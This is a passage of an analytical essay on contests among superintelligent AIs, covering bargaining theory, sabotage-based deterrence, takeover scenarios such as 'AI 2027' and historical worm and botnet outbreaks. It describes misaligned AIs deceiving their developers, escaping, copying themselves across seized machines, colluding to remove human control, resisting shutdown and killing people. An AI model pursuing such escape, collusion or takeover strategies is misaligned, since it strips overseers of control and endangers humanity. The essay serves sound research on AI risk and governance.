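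Goldstein expects this problem to be severe with AI because the balance of power could change quickly. New abilities may appear suddenly as models grow, and AIs may improve themselves. Gradual changes are easier to manage because the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go. A lasting compromise is also hard to find because some bargains would themselves change the balance of power, either strengthening an AI by letting it improve itself or weakening it by letting people switch it off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that preventive wars and attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first share a mechanism of this kind.

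In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's account, the leader attacks because it is ahead, but in the bargaining model, the side that expects to lose ground has the strongest reason to fight. If the leader is pulling away, that side is the laggard, though its odds of winning are poor. If the laggard is catching up, the leader has a reason to attack before it loses its lead.

Bargaining can also fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A still thinks it would win with probability 0.6, but B thinks its own chance is 0.7. A then demands at least 0.5 of the prize and B at least 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole. In this example, they can agree only if their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1.2. Goldstein thinks disagreement is especially likely between AIs and people. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there have been no earlier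 wars between AIs and people to learn from, and both sides have reasons to bluff. Two AIs might estimate each other's abilities better than people can, but they would have no record of past wars either. An AI that proved its strength by revealing how it would attack would also help its rival prepare a defence.

If a fight begins, the two sides may still limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. A side that holds back while the other doesn't gets nothing. Each will hold back only if it expects the other to, so they need an obvious line that both recognise, as states have with national borders or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein worries that AIs and people have few such lines in common, since an AI may have no cities, territory or civilians. Rival AIs may have more in common with each other. They might agree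 not to attack each other's main data centres, for example, although that agreement would not protect people.

### Whether AIs could keep promises better than states

States have trouble making binding promises because no higher authority can enforce them and outsiders cannot inspect a government's intentions. AIs might partly solve the second problem. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI, describes research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. If one AI can check, before making a deal, that another will keep its word later, it no longer needs to fight now.

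This is easiest to imagine with short programs. A modern AI consists of a huge number of weights, and Goldstein points out that people have little insight into how such a system will pursue its goals. Another AI might understand it better, but would also have to check that A was running the weights it had handed over, that A had no hidden copies, and that nobody would retrain A later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more pessimistic. They expect AIs that simply maximise their goals to break a promise whenever doing so serves those goals, unless designers have given them a basic drive to tell the truth and keep agreements.

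Two AIs might go further and build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. In the example above, a mixture that gave A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's 0.4 would suit both better than fighting, provided that they trusted how the successor was built. This would also prevent the later betrayal, because there would no longer be two sides. But the joint successor could be a singleton, so AIs that are very good at making commitments may avoid war and still produce a unipolar outcome.

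### Whether a balance among AIs would protect people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each new AI had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would give people a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could bargain for it. Small states often gain influence this way, by joining coalitions. A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that people who could not defeat a superintelligence by themselves might still decide a conflict between two of them.

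The 10 percent example depends on the AIs turning out differently from one another. If developers all use similar training methods and make the same mistake, the whole population might be misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become civilian casualties in a long war among AIs. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours a world of many AIs but lists as a drawback of such a world the constant risk that one of them will attempt a takeover.

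The essay's preferred designs are meant to avoid creating such contenders. One of them, *comprehensive AI services*, replaces the single general agent with many specialised systems. Each does a limited task, and together they can do nearly everything, including the research that improves them. The engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed this approach, argues that people can prevent collusion among such systems by making them different from one another, limiting what they remember and communicate, and having some of them look for faults in others' work. Goldstein also suggests that a wide range of designs might make it harder for AIs to coordinate. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, whom twenty people can overpower only if they act together.

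Karnofsky replies that a balance among AIs doesn't help people if the AIs share an interest in removing human control. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humanity. He illustrates this with AIs only about as capable as people, assuming that training such a system takes about 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computers used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is at least 5 percent of the world's working-age population, before the AIs earn money to rent more machines.

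Karnofsky's calculation shows how strong a united group of AIs could be, but he sets aside the question of why they would unite. He asks the reader to imagine that people consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Bargaining theory gives reasons to doubt that they would. The coalition's members would have to divide the world afterwards, and each would have to worry that a stronger partner would turn on it once people were defeated. Some might do better by exposing the plot and winning people's trust. These difficulties matter less if the AIs are copies with the same goals, if they can bind themselves as described above, or if they expect people to shut them all down.

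Drexler's measures and Karnofsky's warning therefore partly concern different situations. Limited systems that people deliberately keep separate have far fewer opportunities to combine than long-running agents that companies connect for profit. In either situation, if a coalition of AIs defeated humanity, the result would be a multipolar takeover rather than one AI's victory over its rivals, at least until the partners fell out or merged.

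### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments are rivals too, and they might intervene before a superintelligence existed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every state knows this, none should try. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

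Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop a project before it can succeed. They think this is possible because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to protect and on fragile chip supply chains. Their clearest red line is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which could produce an overwhelming lead or an AI that nobody controls. They also want states to keep talking, escalate in steps and let others verify what they are doing, so that sabotage doesn't come as a surprise or lead to war.

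In *Refining MAIM*, an early critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that the threats may not be credible. He also worries that autonomous AI research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if that proved too short. Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the disagreement about timing, because nobody has yet observed AI research without people involved.

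Monitoring is also hard for reasons other than speed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite limited visibility, the difficulty of tracing attacks and uncertain retaliation as further differences from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a project that might fail is less attractive whoever sabotages it. That is a fair answer on those two points, but a state that can't tell whether a project is close to success may still strike too early or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence.

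The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still slow the state down, force it to spend heavily on protection and reveal its intentions. This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to delay a dominant project, but a weaker defence of the claim that the threat alone would stop anyone from starting one.

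A lack of retaliation could also make a race less stable than the nuclear standoff. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons with probability π, and otherwise brings retaliation that does damage *D*. Ignoring other losses, the strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than *D*(1 − π)/π. If the chance of success is 10 percent, victory has to be worth more than nine times the damage. In the model's race to advanced AI, fear of retaliation doesn't deter anyone, because the winner dominates its rivals completely and nobody is left to retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the same race and concludes that commitment problems add substantially to the risk of war before one state develops advanced AI. The weaker state, like B, would do better to fight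 now than to trust a promise of restraint.

Fearon himself doubts that the winner would dominate so completely. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that advanced AI is very unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear attack. An opponent could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, choose its actions at random or find other ways to deliver its weapons. A first strike would also need an enormous number of things to go right, and the attacker could not test it realistically beforehand. A nuclear-armed state that was far behind in AI would therefore still be dangerous to invade. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to attack a rival's AI project. In the same collection, Karl Mueller emphasises that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the truth.

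These arguments concern states, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs as independent threats. Nuclear weapons deter a state partly because it has cities to lose. An AI spread across other people's computers might not care about any city, and Goldstein notes that its data centres might be inside cities, so a government could hardly attack the AI without killing its own people or someone else's. Sabotage works best against a known project in a known place. It could stop a developer from building a dangerous AI, or cut off an AI still in its developer's data centre, but would be much less useful once copies were running elsewhere.

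Deterrence may become more dangerous as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over racing, but warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Other strategists would rather make winning the race less decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, so that a state can withstand a rival's head start without having to strike first. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, states would be preparing their defences before the lag starts to put them at a disadvantage.

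## Written scenarios of contests between AIs

In a scenario exercise, a writer chooses a starting point, usually the present, and describes in detail one way events could go from there. The writer tries to include the many factors that would decide a real contest but that formulas for attack and bargaining leave out, such as who owns the chips and which AI a government trusts.

### How authors choose what happens

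The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The team began in the present and asked what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over many times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, but the one they reached was the end of humanity, so they added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

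One of the team, Eli Lifland, explains their choices in an interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). They wrote what they thought was most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. They had to make smaller details specific even when every option was improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent probability to the goals their AI ends up with.

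Choosing the most likely event at every point would also mislead. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, an author who always chose the most likely event would never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67 percent. The team therefore tried to avoid making the story too normal, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more extraordinary events.

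*AI 2027* has one American company well ahead of the others because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when drafting began in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but the team kept this assumption because changing it would have affected the whole story.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios. The researchers chose them partly for their diversity, so that policymakers could test a plan against all of them. CFG charts them by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. Because the five futures are incompatible, readers are less likely to mistake them for a single forecast.

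### *AI 2027*: a takeover without an escape

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent-4 in September 2027. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

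In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 doesn't need to steal any computers because OpenBrain finds it useful enough to let it run nearly all of the company's compute. Officials also come to rely on its advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. By 2028, people still have to approve its major decisions, but they almost always do.

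Lifland explains this choice in Filan's interview. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an AI that escaped would probably fall behind the AIs that stayed. It would also risk discovery, which would unite people against it. An AI that stayed might end up directing first the company and then the government. Lifland thinks escape makes the most sense for an AI that cannot pass its goals on to its successor, because that AI would also lose by staying.

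The rival AI also survives. In early 2028 DeepCent's model is only mildly superhuman, while Agent-5 is far beyond any human by the middle of that year. The Chinese model is misaligned too, and it works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each persuades its own country to arm, and in 2029 they propose a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. This AI officially serves both countries but actually serves the goals of the two AIs, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

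Agent-5 prefers a deal to a fight despite its enormous lead, as the bargaining model would predict. In the more hopeful branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and takes over most of its American competitors' compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. It also builds an AI that seems to be aligned. This branch also ends with a deal between the two countries, but only the Chinese AI is misaligned. The authors tried to write a version with a longer and safer slowdown but could not find one that seemed realistic.

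Filan asks why Agent-4 aligns its successor at the first attempt when people have failed for years. Lifland accepts that a problem that is hard for people is probably somewhat hard for AIs too, but answers that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much skilled thought into it, and that copying existing goals into a new AI may be easier than giving it different ones. This answer is reasonable but a guess, and Agent-4's whole strategy of staying inside the company depends on its being right.

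The extinction at the end of the scenario is less certain than the loss of control. Lifland himself puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 percent, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources.

### A contest with two close rivals

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is the most detailed story of AIs competing with one another. Veld makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. Two American companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. He also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government reacts more competently, and that persuasion by AIs matters more.

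Before Agent-4 exists, the close race leads all three companies to sell powerful agents sooner, because they need money to keep up. A NeuroMorph agent causes four deaths in a hospital by removing a safety check to make the software faster. The public is furious, Congress requires companies to submit their models for testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain uses 3 percent. China, more than six months behind, steals an OpenBrain model and develops it into an AI called Deep-1.

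Agent-4 appears in September and soon expects OpenBrain to discover its real aims. It regards escaping alone as a last resort because it would have little compute and no allies, so it lets China steal a copy of it. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, is supposed to study the copy but secretly allies with it. The two run hundreds of thousands of copies side by side in DeepCent's data centres, and Deep-1 improves so much that the company renames it Deep-2.

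In October a whistleblower reveals the evidence against Agent-4. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge and adopt Elaris's AI, Elara-3, as their main model. The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 casts enough doubt on it to make the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. China also freezes its copy, but Agent-4 escapes first.

By November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time. The president moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, where 300,000 automated researchers work on Elara-3. Agent-4 makes its weights public and offers to help dozens of governments that fear American domination. The United States threatens to punish any country that accepts, and offers 15 percent of its own AI compute to those that refuse and allow inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil,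 start using Agent-4, and many give it a military role.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at 10 percent. They also know that Elara-3 will soon surpass them, because the United States has far more compute. In December they try to provoke a wider war. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, but the American response is limited. The two AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal, and the three agree to divide the universe beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

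A public arms-control treaty hides this agreement from most of the world. The treaty's members first shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute, at great economic cost. During 2028 they build new chips that can run only a jointly designed AI, again called Consensus-1, which enforces both the treaty and the secret agreement. The three AIs keep to the agreement. Humanity survives under an American-led world government, with a quarter of the resources it might have had.

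### The assumptions that decide the outcome

If Elara-3 were misaligned, the same contest would end with three AIs dividing everything among themselves. Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and that having more competitors raises the chance that at least one succeeds. The chance of at least one failure also rises. At least one commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that Elara-3 would turn out so well.

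The second condition is that America's advantage in compute matters more than Agent-4's advantage in skill. If Agent-4 could improve just as quickly in its host countries, it would have no reason to settle in December. This is also why Veld thinks the story depends more on the speed of the takeoff than on the year. In a takeoff lasting ten years, governments could not recover a lost lead in a few weeks by moving chips from one company to another, but they would have more time to notice what was happening.

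The deal looks strange because the two misaligned AIs get three quarters of the prize with only a 10 percent chance of winning a war. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the American side gets all of it if the takeover fails. Fighting is then worth 0.9 to that side, minus its losses from the war. It should accept a quarter only if those losses would be at least 0.65. According to Veld, Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and, like the people it represents, prefers a safe share to a gamble on everything. Its opponents expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, so they are willing to risk destruction. These preferences could justify the split, since people who kept Earth and a quarter of the universe might not value the rest very much. They also mean that an AI could gain a great deal by threatening a war it would probably lose.

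The deal also requires inspectors to find nearly all the world's large computers. The parties hope that less than 5 percent of AI compute stays hidden, and early inspections rely on a way of recognising Agent-4 that it cannot evade. Veld calls this highly uncertain.

He also admits that he chose the branch in which the treaty holds largely because it was easier to model. In the other branch, the AIs attempt a takeover and a world war follows. He finds it hard to say which branch is more likely, so the peaceful ending is not a prediction that rival AIs would settle. Commenting on the story, Kokotajlo finds the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. But he takes the story seriously because similar events often happen in the role-playing exercises his team runs.

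Readers raised other problems in the comments, and Veld answered several of them:

- One reader asked why Deep-1 would risk sharing its computers with a more intelligent AI that might push it aside. Veld replied that DeepCent's staff trust Deep-1 more and would shut down Agent-4 at its request, and that Deep-1 expects to lose to the Americans anyway. He conceded that a slower and more cautious merger would be more rational.
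- To make its threat believable, Agent-4 has to reveal weapons that it would rather hide. Veld answered that without a deal it would attack at once, so a warning would give Elara-3 too little time to do much about it.
- A commenter expected people to forget the hospital deaths within days and then demand an end to AI, not safer AI. Veld thought this quite possible, but noted that the most drastic measures in his story come from the president and not from Congress.
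- Another thought that the story neglected the fight over chips. Veld had estimated in a longer draft that sabotage would slow AI progress by about 10 percent. The commenter thought it could be far more, since power supplies and employees are also vulnerable.

The most basic objection to AI 2027 came from a reader who could not see how an AI that ignores instructions or gets careless turns into one with a plan to rule the world. The scenario mostly assumes this change. Agent-4 "has crystallized a set of long-term goals" by September, and the rest of the plot follows from those goals. Thorstad raises a similar objection to arguments that AIs will seek power.

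### Stories in which AIs escape and multiply

In Alvin Anestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), which also branches off from *AI 2027*, AIs start copying themselves across the internet in mid-2026, after somebody publishes the weights of a capable model. In the scenario, about 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, a million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. In November 2026, 70 percent of the copies are trying to earn money, often for the people who released them. 20 percent work for states in cyberwarfare, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent are trying to cause destruction.

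The population doubles about every six weeks from November to April, then grows much more slowly. Anestrand told a commenter that he had originally expected larger effects, but that an AI of roughly human ability needs so much hardware that only a few million copies could run outside its developer's control. Governments cannot remove all the copies without closing most data centres. But the copies don't have enough compute to improve themselves much, so they remain weaker than the AIs inside the leading companies. In this scenario, the escaped AIs complete the first two of the six steps and get little further.

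In October 2027, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it, escapes and begins to build its own successor. The United States and China become frightened enough to really cooperate. They jointly develop an aligned superintelligence and install new hardware that shuts the escaped AIs out. Agent-5 has fewer resources than its opponent, but each side could badly damage the other, so Agent-5 accepts territory in space. In Anestrand's story, a year of trouble with weaker AIs makes governments willing to act together.

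The escaped AI wins in Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022). Nicknamed Clippy, it takes over about a billion devices, uses them to train itself into something much more capable, and wipes out humanity within a month. An attempt to lock down the internet stops only the companies that obey the order, and causes a global recession. Of these stories, this one is the closest to the scenario of an AI that gains power by seizing computers. It differs from Anestrand's timeline mainly in the hardware the AI needs. Branwen assumes that an AI can train a stronger version of itself on a huge number of scattered machines, while Anestrand assumes that it would need data centres that it cannot get.

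In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, some copies of an AI escape while others stay inside its developer and continue to improve. The AI kills most people and offers the survivors help if they surrender. In Filan's interview, Lifland mentions this story as a case where escape might make sense, because an AI already strong enough to win doesn't need to outpace its rivals.

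In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story, in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and humanity dies. They compare the situation to a game against a much stronger chess program, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and they don't present the plot as a forecast. If they are right, showing that this plot is implausible doesn't refute their conclusion, but the plot isn't evidence for it either. The conclusion depends on their separate argument that a superintelligence would be that much stronger than humans and would want something incompatible with human survival.

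| Scenario | Leader's head start | Source of its compute | Fate of rivals | Fate of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two to three months over China | Its developer, then factories and data centres that governments let it build | The Chinese AI shares in a joint successor | Nearly all die in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A few months at most | Half the world's AI compute, pooled by the government | The misaligned Chinese AI gets a deal | Survive, with power in few hands |
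| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | One month over two American rivals | OpenBrain, then DeepCent, then host governments | Three AIs divide space | Survive with a quarter of space |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | About two months | Machines outside its developer's control | A stronger, aligned AI contains it and grants it territory | Survive a pandemic and share space |
| Branwen's story | No comparable rival | About a billion seized devices | Nobody can stop it | Die within a month |
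| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | No rival able to stop it | Its developer, then machines elsewhere | Nobody can stop it | Die |

In the first four rows, a strong rival exists and no AI destroys it. In the last two, one AI wins because nobody of similar strength opposes it. Whether a story has a single victor therefore depends mainly on whether its author includes a strong rival near the beginning. The four settlements all derive from *AI 2027*, so they are not independent evidence that rivals would make peace. Veld says he took Consensus-1 from it after two other endings ran into problems. He can't tell whether this reflects his own lack of imagination or something real about such contests.

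The settlements don't always lead to many centres of power, either. Consensus-1 controls most of the world's AI chips in Veld's story and has no rival in *AI 2027*, so it could be a singleton. Lifland expects global governance to become much stronger even if many AIs exist, because some future technologies might let anyone who had them cause a catastrophe. Filan, drawing on a previous guest, Guive Assadi, suggests that if AIs always expect more capable ones to come later, they might respect the property of weaker parties, including people, so that their successors do the same for them. Lifland replies that intelligence has limits, so an AI could eventually stop worrying about successors.

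### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

Most of the contest in these stories takes place from 2027 onwards, so it can't yet be checked against events. But several also cover 2026, and some of their predictions can be compared with what has happened.

*AI 2027* predicted the speed of research well. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to make algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, about twice as fast by the end of the year and three times as fast in January 2027. They attribute about half of all AI progress to better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing as before, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress doubles the speed of overall progress. METR estimates that overall progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. By the same arithmetic, AI was making algorithms improve about 2.6 times as fast if it caused 80 percent of that increase, and less than twice as fast if Tadepalli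 is right about its share. The story's prediction for late 2026 is close to this range. The comparison is rough, because METR measured progress against a period in which AI was already helping a little.

The prediction that one company would be clearly ahead was less accurate. *AI 2027* put the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. By the start of 2026 several seemed to be competing for the lead, which is why Veld wrote his version. Lifland now thinks his team could have foreseen this, since OpenAI's lead had come mainly from starting to use large amounts of compute earlier.

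AIs misbehaved sooner than *AI 2027* suggested. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a review written nine months into the scenario's timeline, concludes that alignment problems were arriving well before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this conclusion, because nothing as serious happens in *AI 2027* until Agent-4 appears.

Anestrand's population of self-copying AIs does not seem to have appeared. His timeline has 100,000 of them by November 2026, along with emergency teams in governments around the world, which would be hard to overlook. The failure counts against his date and his assumption that publishing a capable model would be enough. It is weaker evidence about whether a much stronger AI could spread in this way. "The Plateau", one of CFG's five futures, was also wrong. In it, a shortage of data limits progress in 2026, whereas progress sped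 up. But CFG included it for variety and did not forecast it.

*AI 2027* was always at the fast end of what its authors expected, and co-author Scott Alexander describes it in *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The blogger titotal criticised the model behind its dates. Lifland says his team corrected several faults as a result, though he rejects the claim that such exercises have little value. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything moved from 2028 to about 2030. Lifland gave these figures before METR's estimate, and already said then that the dates might have to move earlier again.

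### What a story can establish

Writing out a contest in full is a good way to find gaps in an argument. Kokotajlo concedes that in the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He also hadn't thought carefully about what two misaligned AIs would do if one received a copy of the other. These gaps are easy to miss in a formula with one attacker and one defender, but an author will run into them when deciding what happens next. Veld's story also shows that an AI might resist removal by making itself useful to governments, which the history of hijacked computers alone would not suggest.

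A coherent story can also refute a claim that something is impossible. *AI 2027* describes a way a misaligned AI might gain power without escaping, so anyone who says this could never happen has to say which step fails.

A story can't show how likely its ending is. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, though its ending may still be likely because many different stories could lead to it. Estimating the chance that one AI defeats its rivals would require knowing how many of the possible paths end that way and how likely each one is, which can't be learned from a handful of stories, several of them by people who work together.

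Some scenarios aren't meant as predictions. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a follow-up that Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that this plan is a proposal in which governments act as its authors hope they would.

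## What past worms and botnets show about seizing computers

Branwen's fictional AI takes over about a billion devices and wins, while the self-copying AIs in Anestrand's timeline run short of suitable hardware after a few million copies. No AI has spread on either scale, but people have released much simpler programs that took over tens of thousands of computers or more, in one case within minutes. Researchers measured four of these outbreaks in detail.

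| Program | Machines | Doubling time at first | What held it back | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | More than 359,000 | 37 minutes | It ran out of vulnerable machines | It paused on a preset date and resumed in August |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Its own traffic clogged the networks | Owners restarted and patched their machines |
| Conficker, 2008 | 4.6 to 15 million, depending on the count | Spread over months | Defenders cut it off from its makers | Nearly a million machines still carried it six years later |
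| Mirai, 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000, with a brief peak of 600,000 | 75 minutes | Restarts removed it, and companies repaired devices | About 100,000 devices were left by February 2017 |

### How fast they spread and how long they lasted

On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement centre in San Diego, counted more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Such growth is exponential only at first. It slows as more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected or immune. Code Red was due to start spreading again on 1 August, and in late July a contributor to the network operators' thread *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* expected it to infect 100,000 to 300,000 machines within hours because owners were patching so slowly. According to the same thread, the Morris worm of 1988 reached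 an estimated 10 percent of the internet's computers, a far larger share than Code Red did.

Slammer spread much faster, with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate a single copy becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Slammer took about ten minutes to reach 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, because after the first three minutes the networks could not carry any more of its traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports that many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, which was almost complete before the blocking began. Slammer contained no destructive instructions, but the congestion disabled cash machines and an emergency call centre's terminals, and led airlines to cancel flights. The worm was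 easy to remove, however. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said that people only had to restart the server and patch it or close it off.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was much larger and lasted much longer. Several studies, including *Conficker and beyond*, have examined the worm, but nobody knows exactly how large it was. Reports from the time range from 7 to 15 million machines, while the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers formed to fight it, counted 4.6 million. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* explains that even this figure could be too high or too low because the group counted internet addresses. One laptop may use several addresses, and a whole office may share one.

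The working group blocked the channels through which Conficker's makers sent instructions, rather than trying to reach every infected machine. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that nearly everyone interviewed for the group's own review thought this had worked. But according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), two small errors in March 2009 let the makers regain part of the botnet. In April they used it to sell a fake anti-virus program, which close to a million people bought. Police in several countries arrested members of the ring in 2011.

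The clean-up went badly. About 6.5 million computers carried the worm when the group shut down its control system, and Dark Reading (2012) reported 1.7 million at the end of 2011. Asghari and colleagues still found nearly a million after six years. National clean-up centres had no visible effect on the rate of clean-up, and infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some of these neglected machines also became part of a second botnet.

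Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) traces its spread from a single starting point in August 2016 to nearly 65,000 devices 20 hours later. Its operators used the devices to flood chosen targets with traffic, and in October an attack on the company Dyn disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 in late November, when a new version reached routers that earlier ones could not. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon afterwards. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had been the worst affected, fell by 98.5 percent between September and February, probably because the company took action.

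Restarting a device also removed Mirai from it. Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* drew on 300 million attempted infections and found that Mirai and its descendants could not sustain themselves. Suppose that every 100 infected devices infect 80 others before they drop out. A population of 100,000 then shrinks to 80,000, then 64,000, and eventually to nothing. If the operators add 20,000 devices in every round, the population stays at 100,000. So a botnet can look stable even though it would die out if its operators stopped adding devices. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that household devices with the same weakness were still widely exposed nearly ten years later, so operators have had no shortage of devices to add.

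Very simple programs can therefore take the first of the six steps, getting machines that nobody gave them, as long as any machine will do. The evidence on the second step is mixed. Conficker stayed on its machines for years, but its makers could no longer use them, and Mirai's operators could use their devices but had to keep recapturing them. Defenders were far too slow to prevent any of these infections, but they succeeded by cutting the machines off from the people who gave the orders. That would work against an AI that runs in one place and uses a botnet only as a tool, but it might not work against an AI that runs on the seized machines, because each copy could decide for itself what to do next.

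All four outbreaks were also conspicuous at some point, so people noticed them. A program that took over fewer machines and did nothing to draw attention might not appear in any measurement study.

### Programs that fought over the same machines

On several occasions the authors of one malicious program have set it against another. These are the nearest precedents for rival AIs contesting compute.

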